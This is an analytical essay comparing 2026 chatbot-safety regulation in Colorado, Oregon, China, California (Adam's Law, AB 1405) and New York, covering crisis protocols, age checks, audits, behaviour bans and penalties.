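The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises a law that covers AI systems that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must refer these users to a crisis service and escalate the response when there are "repeated or severe crisis indicators", which the law doesn't define.

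Operators must also take "technically feasible measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexual content for minors, and "reasonable measures" to keep it from simulating emotional dependence or isolating minors from people in their lives. Under a "reasonable" standard, a company can usually weigh a safeguard's cost against the risk. "Technically feasible" seems stricter, since an expensive safeguard can still be feasible, but it sets no minimum for how well the safeguard has to work. If one filter blocks 90% of sexual messages and a slower one blocks 99%, both are feasible.

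California's SB 243 protects minors only when the operator knows their age, so an operator benefits from not asking. Colorado goes further by requiring operators to estimate users' ages with "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but Tobey and colleagues note that it applies only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

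### The attorney general's August proposal

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which Weiser's office filed on August 11, covers the chatbot law and a separate law on automated decisions about things like jobs and housing. For most of the chatbot law's vague phrases, the document lists factors the department would consider.

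To decide whether an operator had taken all technically feasible measures, the department would look at the safeguards other companies use and the technology on the market. It would also consider whether the operator had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether they still worked after a model update. If the preferred safeguard was unavailable, the department could ask why the operator hadn't substantially changed the service or declined to offer it.

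For reasonable measures against emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the operator had tested its safeguards against particular kinds of reply to a minor:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor
- encouraging the child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults
- encouraging the child to keep conversations secret
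- presenting the chatbot as the child's main relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child
- using guilt, loneliness or abandonment to keep the child talking

This comes close to a behaviour standard, because it names things a chatbot shouldn't say. Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!" would probably belong in the last category if the user were a minor. But the operator runs the tests, and the proposal sets no passing mark. An operator whose chatbot encouraged secrecy in 5 of 100 test conversations couldn't tell from the rules whether that was good enough.

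Colorado's proposal defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators" as signs of suicide risk that either recur across a user's conversations or reach a heightened level on an "evidence-based method". SB 243 uses the term "evidence-based" without defining it, but Colorado's proposal would require the method to be scientifically tested, including for its sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom it identifies) and its specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it doesn't flag). It names four examples, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. An operator that only searched messages for the word "suicide" would have trouble meeting this definition.

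The examples may not transfer easily to chatbots, though, because they rely on asking a person set questions, while software that monitors a chat only reads it. One example is a single item from a depression questionnaire about how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. An operator could have its chatbot ask the user these questions, or could check its software's judgements against people's answers to the questionnaire, but a study of the questionnaire alone would provide little evidence about the software.

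The proposal lets operators decide what escalation involves. An operator could pass the conversation to a member of staff, call the emergency services or show a larger hotline banner. It would have to describe its choice to the department, and the proposal lists a dozen examples of what the description could include. One is when and why the operator would offer no crisis resources and involve no human despite detecting a risk. The Raines allege that this happened with many of Adam's messages. Others are how the protocol treats indirect signs of risk and risk that builds up over repeated conversations, the two areas in which the independent tests found chatbots weakest. Because these are only examples, an operator could leave some of them out.

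### Detailed rules for disclosure and age

The department was much more specific about disclosures. For minors, a chatbot with a screen would need a permanent notice that it is AI, in type at least as large as the largest other text on the interface. For adults, a notice at the start of each day's first conversation and every three hours would be enough. Pausing, opening a new thread or switching to another character would not restart the three hours, because the proposal counts the conversation as continuous.

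These rules are easy to write and check because they concern the size and timing of a notice. The department understandably left open what a chatbot should do when a user refuses help for the third time, because nobody has established the right response. The proposal therefore gives operators less guidance on the most dangerous conversations than on any others.

The age rules are in between. An operator couldn't rely only on users' statements of their age, and couldn't make a government ID the only way to prove it. It couldn't treat a user as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive check. It would have to revise its age estimates as new evidence appeared, such as a user regularly talking about high school. The department would also count it against an operator if its sign-up form automatically filled in an adult's birth date.

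The method would have to be about as accurate as the industry standard. That standard rises as the technology improves, but if the whole industry is bad at recognising teenagers, an operator could meet it with an inaccurate method.

The proposal would also clarify which products the law covers. Some exemptions depend on whether a service is designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. For companionship, the department would consider whether users can give the chatbot a name, avatar or backstory, and whether it remembers past conversations. For dependence, it would also consider whether the operator tests its safeguards and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Safety work could therefore help exempt a product from parts of the law, which gives operators equally strong reasons to do the work and to exaggerate it on paper.

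### Reports that someone could check

Operators will have to report every year on their crisis referrals and protocols, as in California. Besides the number of referrals, the August proposal would require them to report the total number of conversations, so that the state could calculate a referral rate, and the share of referrals that went to users who had actually shown signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

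The second figure would distinguish the two operators in the earlier example, which both reported 12,000 referrals. The one that recognised 9,000 of its 10,000 users in crisis would report 75% accuracy, and the one that recognised 4,000 would report 33%. But a third operator that recognised only 1,000 of its 10,000 and made no mistaken referrals would report 100%.

To expose the third operator, the state would need to know what share of users in crisis the software missed. The proposal requires operators to describe how they identify and measure such failures and to report the results, but it lets them choose the measures. The attorney general could apparently be stricter, since the law lets him require any additional metrics needed to judge whether the protocols work. He could have operators draw a random sample of users their software hadn't flagged and pay clinicians to read the conversations.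 If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users is typical and the software misses half of them, about seven or eight of every 10,000 sampled users would be in crisis. Reviewing that many conversations would be quite feasible for a large company but a heavy load for a small one.

Operators would also report how many users they had mistaken for adults or for minors and how often minors had encountered sexual content. An operator that already files a similar report in another state could send Colorado the same report with an appendix for anything missing.

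The most important addition may be a short clause that would let the department demand records or a demonstration to verify anything in a report. The operator would have 30 days to comply. California's Office of Suicide Prevention has no comparable power under SB 243. A demonstration could presumably include running test messages through the protocol while officials watched, which would be a better check than the FDA's many seafood inspections when the production line wasn't running.

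The department may rarely use this power. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the official estimate of the law's cost, includes no new money or staff, on the assumption that the department will review and publish the reports within its existing budget. Reading a dozen protocols is manageable, but checking whether detection software works as described would take specialists.

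The August text also contained mistakes. It required the first report to cover all of 2027 but set its due date as July 1 of that year, and its age categories left out people who are exactly 25.

### Complaints from parents and businesses

Some parents who have lost children think the law leaves too much to the companies. Lori Schott's daughter Annalee died by suicide in 2020 after becoming addicted to social media. Schott said the phrase "technically feasible" was "two words that gave Big Tech a get-out-of-jail card" (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). She expects companies to avoid building safeguards by saying they aren't feasible. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana's mother, also wants the legislature to strengthen the law in 2027.

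The bill's sponsors replied that Colorado uses similar language for landlords and for companies that hold consumers' data. Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the work on the bill, called it the strongest chatbot law in the country but said the group had pushed for more.

The parents are only partly right, because a company doesn't have the final say on what is feasible or reasonable. The state can disagree and take it to court. The August proposal would also make Schott's scenario harder to defend, because the department could ask why an operator offered a product to minors when it couldn't make it safe. But one factor in an operator's favour is documentation that it considered further safeguards and found them infeasible. The operator writes that documentation itself, and a department with no new staff will have trouble proving it wrong.

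Business groups, by contrast, told Weiser at the October 26 public hearing that the rules could conflict with existing laws and gave them too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department's interim draft, dated October 6, had kept the January 1 start date. Its cover letter said that Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

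In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the interim draft made constructive changes but still went beyond the statutes in places. The Chamber wanted the rules to take effect at least twelve months after publication, or to include a grace period or staged deadlines. It also objected that a promise of lenient enforcement is not binding. This objection seems fair, particularly because Weiser ran for governor in November and a successor will enforce the rules.

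However, a delay wouldn't suspend the law. Operators would still need a crisis protocol on January 1, but without the definitions that specify what it should cover. The Chamber also asked for a chance to correct violations before any penalty. This makes sense for a missed three-hour reminder, but an operator that wrote a crisis protocol and didn't follow it would risk almost no penalty until the department found the problem and sent a warning.

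EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules under both laws. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies that use automated decision tools keep avoiding responsibility.

In its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the department said that comments might lead to significant changes to the August text of the chatbot rules. The law on automated decisions requires Weiser to adopt its rules before January 1, and he has been handling the chatbot rules in the same document.

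### Oregon's clinical standard

Oregon took a simpler approach and tied part of its protocol to clinical standards. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given her crisis resources, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention". The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that will be, Tobey and colleagues report. The legislature didn't need to write detailed clinical rules, and the standard can change as clinicians learn more.

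The clause addresses what happens after a user declines help, the point at which many chatbots performed badly in Nepal's tests. In a dispute over Oregon's law, an expert witness could argue that a protocol that only repeats the hotline number falls short, because suicide-prevention training recommends asking what is stopping the person from getting help. The expert would have much less basis for that argument under a law that requires only a referral.

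Courts similarly judge doctors against what competent members of the profession do. But doctors have had a long time to work out their standards, and chatbots are new. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so an operator may be able to find an expert to defend a mediocre protocol. The best practices also come from human counselling and may not suit software that can't see the user or stay with her.

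Oregon's standard also applies only when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts. It adds no protection for the user in Peart's study who mentions poor sleep and loss of appetite while asking about dinner.

### China's draft measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The draft covers services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The final terms may differ, but the draft shows how much further a regulator can go in writing the protocol.

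When a user explicitly says they will kill or harm themselves, China's draft rules require a human to take over the conversation and the operator to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Operators must collect these contacts in advance for children and elderly users. They must also watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, step in when they find them, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

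Human takeover is more demanding than anything in Colorado's proposal, and it would be expensive. ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, but OpenAI's figures indicate the scale. If the rule applied to all of the roughly 1.2 million users a week implied by OpenAI's estimate, and each needed half an hour with a member of staff, OpenAI would need 600,000 staff hours a week, or 15,000 full-time employees. The real number would be lower, because the Chinese rule applies only when a user states the intention outright. An operator might also be tempted to recognise fewer such statements, because each one would cost it money.

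China's draft makes it easier for the regulator to notice problems. An operator has to carry out a security assessment when it launches a human-like service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the operator identifies and responds to high-risk users, including how a person takes over the conversation. The operator sends its report to the provincial branch of the regulator, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the company on site. App stores have to check that a service has completed its assessment, so an operator that skips it could lose access to its customers.

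In both places, the operator still gives the first account of its own safety. Colorado would let each operator decide how to respond to a user in crisis and then explain its decision, while the Chinese draft prescribes the response for every operator. Colorado's approach lets operators find a better response than the regulator has thought of. China's makes it easier to prove that an operator failed to respond, because an inspector can ask how many users said they were about to kill themselves and how many of them then spoke to a person.

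The Chinese powers also serve purposes that have little to do with suicide. The same draft bans content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and inspectors who can read conversations to check compliance with a crisis protocol can also search them for political speech. Some people in distress may say less to a chatbot if they expect it to call their family or expect the state to see the transcript.

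## Adam's Law in California: risk assessments and audits

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law in honour of Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It restores the audits that California's legislature cut from SB 243 in 2025, replaces SB 243's provisions on minors with a much longer list of duties, and keeps that law's crisis protocol for users of all ages. Newsom's office described the child safety audits as the first such requirement in the country, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026).

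The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) does not also delay the repeal of SB 243's provisions on minors. For six months, California therefore appears to have no specific rule on break reminders or sexual content for children who use companion chatbots.

### Determining users' ages

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. To determine ages, it relies mainly on a signal from the user's phone or computer. Another California law requires operating system makers to ask for the user's age at account setup and to tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult.

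The age signal may be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the operator must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law accept facial analysis and government ID but reject a user's own statement of age. This clearly improves on SB 243, which protected minors only if the operator knew their age. However, a child who borrows a parent's tablet may still be treated as an adult.

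An operator that excludes children must publish a description of its age checks but is exempt from nearly all the law's other requirements, including the risk assessments and audits. CHAI, Inflection AI and Anthropic already restrict their chatbots to adults. The law may therefore change ChatGPT and Gemini, which admit teenagers, more than it changes apps built for companionship.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

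Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of four covered harms:

- physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The assessment summarises the results of any evaluation of each harm and describes the operator's methods, including the research and public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is sensible because a company can train its chatbot to do well on a public benchmark.

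The law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, and the operator doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator makes a change that materially affects how it works or performs. Large operators replace their models often, so their chatbots will probably need an assessment soon after that date.

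The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identified. It has no such duty for risks it failed to identify, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly. Coglianese and Lazer described this problem. A summer 2026 draft would have reduced it by also requiring operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor, whether or not the operator had noticed the risk. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

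The operator must publish a child safety policy for parents and keep it up to date. It describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents covered harms and how the operator meets its other duties. Like the protocols that operators publish under SB 243, it doesn't have to include test results.

### Crisis protocol and default settings

The crisis protocol for children must include a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to contact the 988 crisis line from the device, or do both.

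The June draft would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk. The final wording is better for a child whose parent is the source of the danger, but it lets an operator always offer a call button and never contact a parent beforehand. The duty starts only when the operator "determines" that the threat is credible and imminent, so an operator with poor detection software will seldom have to act. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages. Under the new law, a court would have to decide whether flags like those amounted to a determination.

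If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families who sue will have a better chance of finding out what the chatbot said.

The default settings are prescriptive rules. For children, the operator must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's long-term memory, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit is about half the time Adam allegedly spent on ChatGPT each day shortly before his death.

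The trade group TechNet reasonably objected that the fixed time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. It also objected that the limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, on which the bill otherwise relies. That objection is weaker, because few operators would conclude from their own assessments that customers should spend less time with the product.

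As an exception, operators can leave memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to keep it from weakening their safeguards, for example by preventing the chatbot from returning to high-risk topics. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and notice worrying patterns. That could help a teenager whose distress emerges gradually, but memory is also what lets a chatbot sustain a relationship.

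### Reasonable measures against listed behaviours

The law lists fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when the user is a child. They include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be human or conscious, discouraging breaks, and telling the child to hide their use of the chatbot. A chatbot also shouldn't encourage children to rely on it for emotional support or claim to understand them because of a special relationship.

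The list became longer and more specific during drafting. The June draft, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), didn't mention romantic interest or emotional reliance. It banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, a phrase business groups called too subjective. The final law instead refers to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is somewhat easier to recognise in a transcript.

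The word "reasonable" makes the list mostly a process rule, even though it reads like a set of behaviour standards. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that it loves her, the operator has broken the law only if its precautions were inadequate. The law sets no maximum rate for such replies, so courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable.

### What the auditor checks

The operator must arrange its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot, whichever is later. After that, it needs one every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers many dedicated companion apps.

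The auditor reports whether the operator has adopted policies for meeting the law's requirements and has followed them. The report also describes the operator's safeguards, the tests it ran on them, any material departures from the law, and the staff and internal controls responsible for compliance. The operator must give the auditor the necessary documents but can forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

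The auditor doesn't have to test the chatbot. Suppose an operator's policy is to run 500 test conversations before each release, and to release the chatbot if it encourages users to keep secrets from their parents in fewer than 10% of them. The tests find a rate of 8%, and the operator releases the chatbot. An auditor can confirm that the operator has a policy and followed it. The auditor might object that a 10% threshold isn't a reasonable measure, but the law provides no figure to support the objection. Auditors of online platforms in Europe have tended to avoid such judgements.

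Checking whether an operator follows its own policy is still worthwhile. An auditor could find out from company records whether an operator had rushed its safety tests to meet a launch date, as the Raines accuse OpenAI of doing. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the audits raise *P2*, the expected penalty for writing a plan and ignoring it. They do much less about an operator that follows a weak plan.

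Within 30 business days of receiving the audit, the operator must send the attorney general a summary that one of the operator's officers has confirmed is accurate. The operator has 90 days to post a more general summary online. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law doesn't define, and must keep it confidential. The operator can redact trade secrets. If the summary omits a serious problem, the attorney general may not learn of the best reason to request the full report, although the complaints system that the attorney general must set up by 2028 may provide other reasons.

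### Two versions of the audit clause

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit clause. In one, the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, and the operator can't make the auditor's fee depend on them. That version applies only if a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, fails to become law. Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before Adam's Law, so the other version, which has neither provision, applies. The official summary of SB 1119 still mentions perjury, which could mislead readers.

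According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state from January 1, 2029. Registered auditors can't audit their own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their staff can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. The audit report must describe the audit's limitations and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for the problems found. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the rules.

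Registration isn't state certification, and the registry must carry a notice that California doesn't endorse the auditors it lists. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed SB 813, which establishes how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Adam's Law doesn't require operators to use these organisations.

AB 1405 expressly allows auditors to accept reasonable pay from the companies they audit. It doesn't provide for random assignment or repeat measurements, which were part of the system that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start negotiating for one as soon as they finish.

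The largest operators must complete their first audits by January 1, 2029, but AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, and the state will not issue registration numbers until that date. For an audit finished in 2028, the only independence requirement in either law appears to be the one in Adam's Law that the auditor be an "independent third-party". Detailed independence rules might not apply to these operators until their second audits, around the end of 2030.

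### From the June draft to the final law

| Provision | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audits | Every year, from 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | Every two years, with the first by 2029 |
| Rules for auditors | Written by the attorney general | Set by AB 1405 |
| Full audit report | Filed with the attorney general | Available to the attorney general for cause |
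| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes | No |
| Annual public report on the audits | Yes | No |
| Punitive damages | Yes | No |

The public report would have summarised each audit and described common failings across the industry. The report and researchers' access to audit data would have let outsiders compare operators. However, in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the report to create "major" annual costs for the attorney general.

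Business groups had requested many of the cuts. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote that outside audits "generally do not advance safety objectives". It argued that auditors need clear standards, and that even career researchers haven't reached firm conclusions about how technology affects children. It also opposed sharing audit reports with researchers, and warned that companies would be less candid in assessments they had to publish. The coalition was right that an accounting firm can't measure a chatbot's effect on a child's mental health. But an auditor could count how often a chatbot claims to be human, and the coalition's argument is no reason to avoid such tests.

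OpenAI wrote in August that it "strongly supports" the bill, including the audits. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but they halted it after child safety advocates and other groups criticised it. The legislature then built on the measure's framework. OpenAI also backed the bill on auditor standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

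*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats the negotiations as a change in OpenAI's approach to state regulation. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to Newsom about the bill the week before it passed. OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT for Teens, so the law may cost it less than it costs a competitor starting from nothing. It isn't clear which late changes, if any, OpenAI was responsible for.

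Child safety groups disagreed about the bill. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it. In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2026) opposed it unless the legislature amended it. By July, the institute was offering its support if the bill borrowed from a stricter New York bill. Some of the softening came from outside industry, as the advocacy group Oakland Privacy had recommended audits every two years instead of every year. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Adam's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

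### NetChoice v. Bonta and compelled speech

The risk assessments may be the part of Adam's Law most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a technology trade group challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The Act required online businesses to assess whether new services could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk.

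In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that this duty probably violated the First Amendment. The duty required companies to give opinions on how speech might harm children, and pressed them to restrict that speech. In 2026 the court rejected a broader argument that the whole act was an unlawful restriction on content. Parts of the act remain blocked on First Amendment and vagueness grounds, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

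California has a better case for requiring chatbot assessments than it had for the earlier law. That law made companies judge material that other people had written, whereas a chatbot operator would evaluate its own product. Much of the assessment would report test results, which are closer to facts than to opinions. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

But an operator can reply that the harm comes from words, and that whether those words would cause severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" is a matter of opinion. Keeping the assessments out of public view may not help against a First Amendment challenge, since businesses had to give the earlier assessments to the attorney general only on request. The Senate Judiciary Committee's First Amendment analysis of SB 1119 covered notices and advertising but not the risk assessments.

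If a court struck down the assessments, the time limits and crisis protocol could survive, because the law allows its parts to stand separately. The audits would be less useful, since auditors would have fewer documented risks to compare with the operator's safeguards.

### Penalties

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The total could be very large if a default setting fails for thousands of children. It is less clear how a court would count the children affected by a missing audit.

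Under Adam's Law, families can sue only over the duties that directly affect the child, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings and the listed behaviours, and not over a skipped risk assessment or audit. They must also show actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and an emotional injury must involve serious distress. The new law has no equivalent of SB 243's $1,000 minimum award.

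Prosecutors therefore have to enforce the assessment duty without routinely receiving the assessments. For large operators, the audit summary should at least show if an assessment is missing. Until 2032, a prosecutor will have to investigate to find out whether a small operator has done its assessment.

### Adding long-term memory to a chatbot

Suppose an operator with $2 billion in revenue has a chatbot that teenagers use. The operator completed its first audit in late 2028, so the next is due in late 2030. In March 2030 it wants to launch a feature that lets the chatbot remember every past conversation.

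The memory feature materially changes how the chatbot works, so the operator needs a new risk assessment. The operator must leave memory off for users under 16 unless a linked parent turns it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it can turn memory on by default if it adds suitable controls, which might include stopping the chatbot from bringing up a user's earlier talk of self-harm. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, so the operator could presumably still use those earlier remarks to decide when to offer a referral.

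A careful operator might simulate a month of conversations between the chatbot and 16-year-olds, with and without the chatbot's memory. Suppose the chatbot encourages emotional reliance in 4% of conversations without memory and 9% with it. The assessment then shows an increased risk, so the operator has to add safeguards. Because it has already had its first audit, it also has to commission another before the launch.

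A less careful operator might run a public benchmark in which every conversation starts from nothing, so memory can't affect the score. The operator writes a paragraph explaining why the benchmark was sufficient, finds no increase in risk, and launches the feature without an audit. Under the law, the careful operator launches later and has an extra expense.

An auditor may notice the flaw in late 2030, after children have used the feature for months. AB 1405 would require an auditor who reported the flaw as a deficiency to describe possible remedies, but neither law requires the operator to adopt them. A prosecutor could argue that the assessment didn't meet the law's requirement to be "comprehensive", but would probably need an expert to prove it.

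The default settings are much easier to enforce. An investigator could find a violation by opening an account as a 14-year-old. If the operator negligently left memory on for 20,000 users under 16 without a parent's permission, it could owe up to $100 million.

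## Bans on specified chatbot behaviour in New York and Connecticut

New York's first companion law, in effect since November 5, 2025, is a process rule. It requires operators to detect when users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct them to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at least once a day and during chats of more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. The Business Council, an employers' group, wrote in a spring 2026 memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that the attorney general had not yet enforced this law or issued rules under it. No enforcement case appears to have become public since.

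The Business Council wanted legislators to see how the 2025 law worked before they passed another. The Assembly nevertheless passed S9051B unanimously in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. Starting January 1, 2027, the new law bans specific chatbot behaviour towards minors. It leaves the 2025 law in place, so operators still need a crisis protocol for users of all ages.

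### The twelve unsafe features

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that does any of the following "at any point" in an interaction with a user:

1. suggests that the chatbot is a human or living character, or feels human emotions
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
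3. presents something as the chatbot's personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
4. flatters the user
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
6. uses health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
7. deceives minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
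9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy about the conversations, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
11. puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produces sexually explicit material

Several of these items describe what a companion chatbot is for. New York's 2025 law treats unprompted emotional questions as one sign that a chatbot is a companion, a point that *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) credits to the Future of Privacy Forum. The first item would cover most Character.AI characters, and apparently a history tool in which the chatbot answers as Abraham Lincoln.

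The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive replies, which seems to include ChatGPT and Gemini. It exempts chatbots that businesses use internally. It also exempts chatbots offered only for customer service, or only for research, technical help or efficiency, if they can't discuss anything else. This second exemption would not cover a general assistant that a student uses for algebra, though it might cover a homework helper that can talk only about algebra.

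### Users of unknown age

An operator may provide the listed features only to users it has checked, using an approved method, and found to be adults. A user of unknown age must therefore get the same restricted chatbot as a child. Without the required check, operators would have an incentive not to ask users' ages, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows is under 18.

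Until the attorney general's rules are in place, an operator can accept a user's word about their age only if they say they are a minor. The operator must offer at least two ways to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check.

The age check is the requirement that an operator could most easily meet without protecting minors. If a 15-year-old gets past an approved method and the operator doesn't know it, the operator can legally provide all twelve features. The new law also doesn't protect adults once an operator has checked their age, so a chatbot that encouraged a 36-year-old to kill himself would not violate it.

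### The case for banning behaviour

Supporters of behaviour bans want a law that companies can't satisfy by writing documents. Brinsa argues that an operator's policy against flattering children is poor evidence of what its chatbot has told them. Under a ban, the penalty depends on the chatbot's replies, so an operator gains nothing by writing a plan it doesn't follow.

The bill's sponsors worried about chatbots that feign sadness when young users try to leave. Under Adam's Law, a prosecutor who found a message like Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!" would still have to show that the operator's precautions were unreasonable. In New York, the attorney general could cite the message itself as an emotional appeal if the operator hadn't established that the user was an adult.

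More than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). Their support suggests that many clinicians consider the listed behaviours harmful, but evidence that a ban reduces the harm can only come after the law takes effect.

### One bad reply in a million

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. New York's law sets no acceptable rate of bad replies. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

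The attorney general could argue that the phrase "at any point" means no pattern is required. An operator could reply that the law bans "design features", and that a stray sentence nobody intended or could reproduce is not a design feature. The operator's reading seems more natural for a reply that occurs one time in a million. It is much harder to defend if the chatbot begs users to stay in 40 of 100 test conversations, because the company could have found and removed this behaviour.

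New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't say whether to count violations by reply, user or feature. Suppose each reply counts separately, and 50,000 New Yorkers of unknown age each get 20 replies a day from one chatbot, or a million replies in all. The operator's maximum penalty would be about $9 million a year if one reply in a million were a violation, and about $9 billion if one in a thousand were.

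A penalty that grows with the number of bad replies works like a tax on them. An operator that can't eliminate bad replies still saves money by reducing them, so a strict rule can be reasonable even when perfect compliance is impossible. But the law doesn't require the attorney general to seek penalties that grow this way.

Besides the fines, a court can order the operator to stop, repay users, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company whose main asset is its model, losing the algorithm could cost far more than the fines. Operators have no grace period to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

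### How a prosecutor would prove a violation

Some features are easy to test. An investigator in New York could tell a chatbot about her parents' divorce, come back the next day with an unrelated question, and see whether it mentions the divorce. She wouldn't have to pose as a child, because the restrictions also apply to users whose age the operator hasn't checked.

Flattery is harder to prove. The Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Brinsa, gives the example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." If the child has just admitted to being bullied, most adults would call this kind, but it could also count as flattery or an emotional appeal. Adam's Law limits the problem by covering only praise that is disproportionate to the context.

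An early version of New York's bill also had a limit, which CCIA (2026), the computer industry's trade association, quoted as covering chatbots that put flattery ahead of the user's safety. CCIA objected that nobody could judge this objectively. The final law drops the comparison with safety and bans all flattery, which may be easier to apply but covers far more harmless replies.

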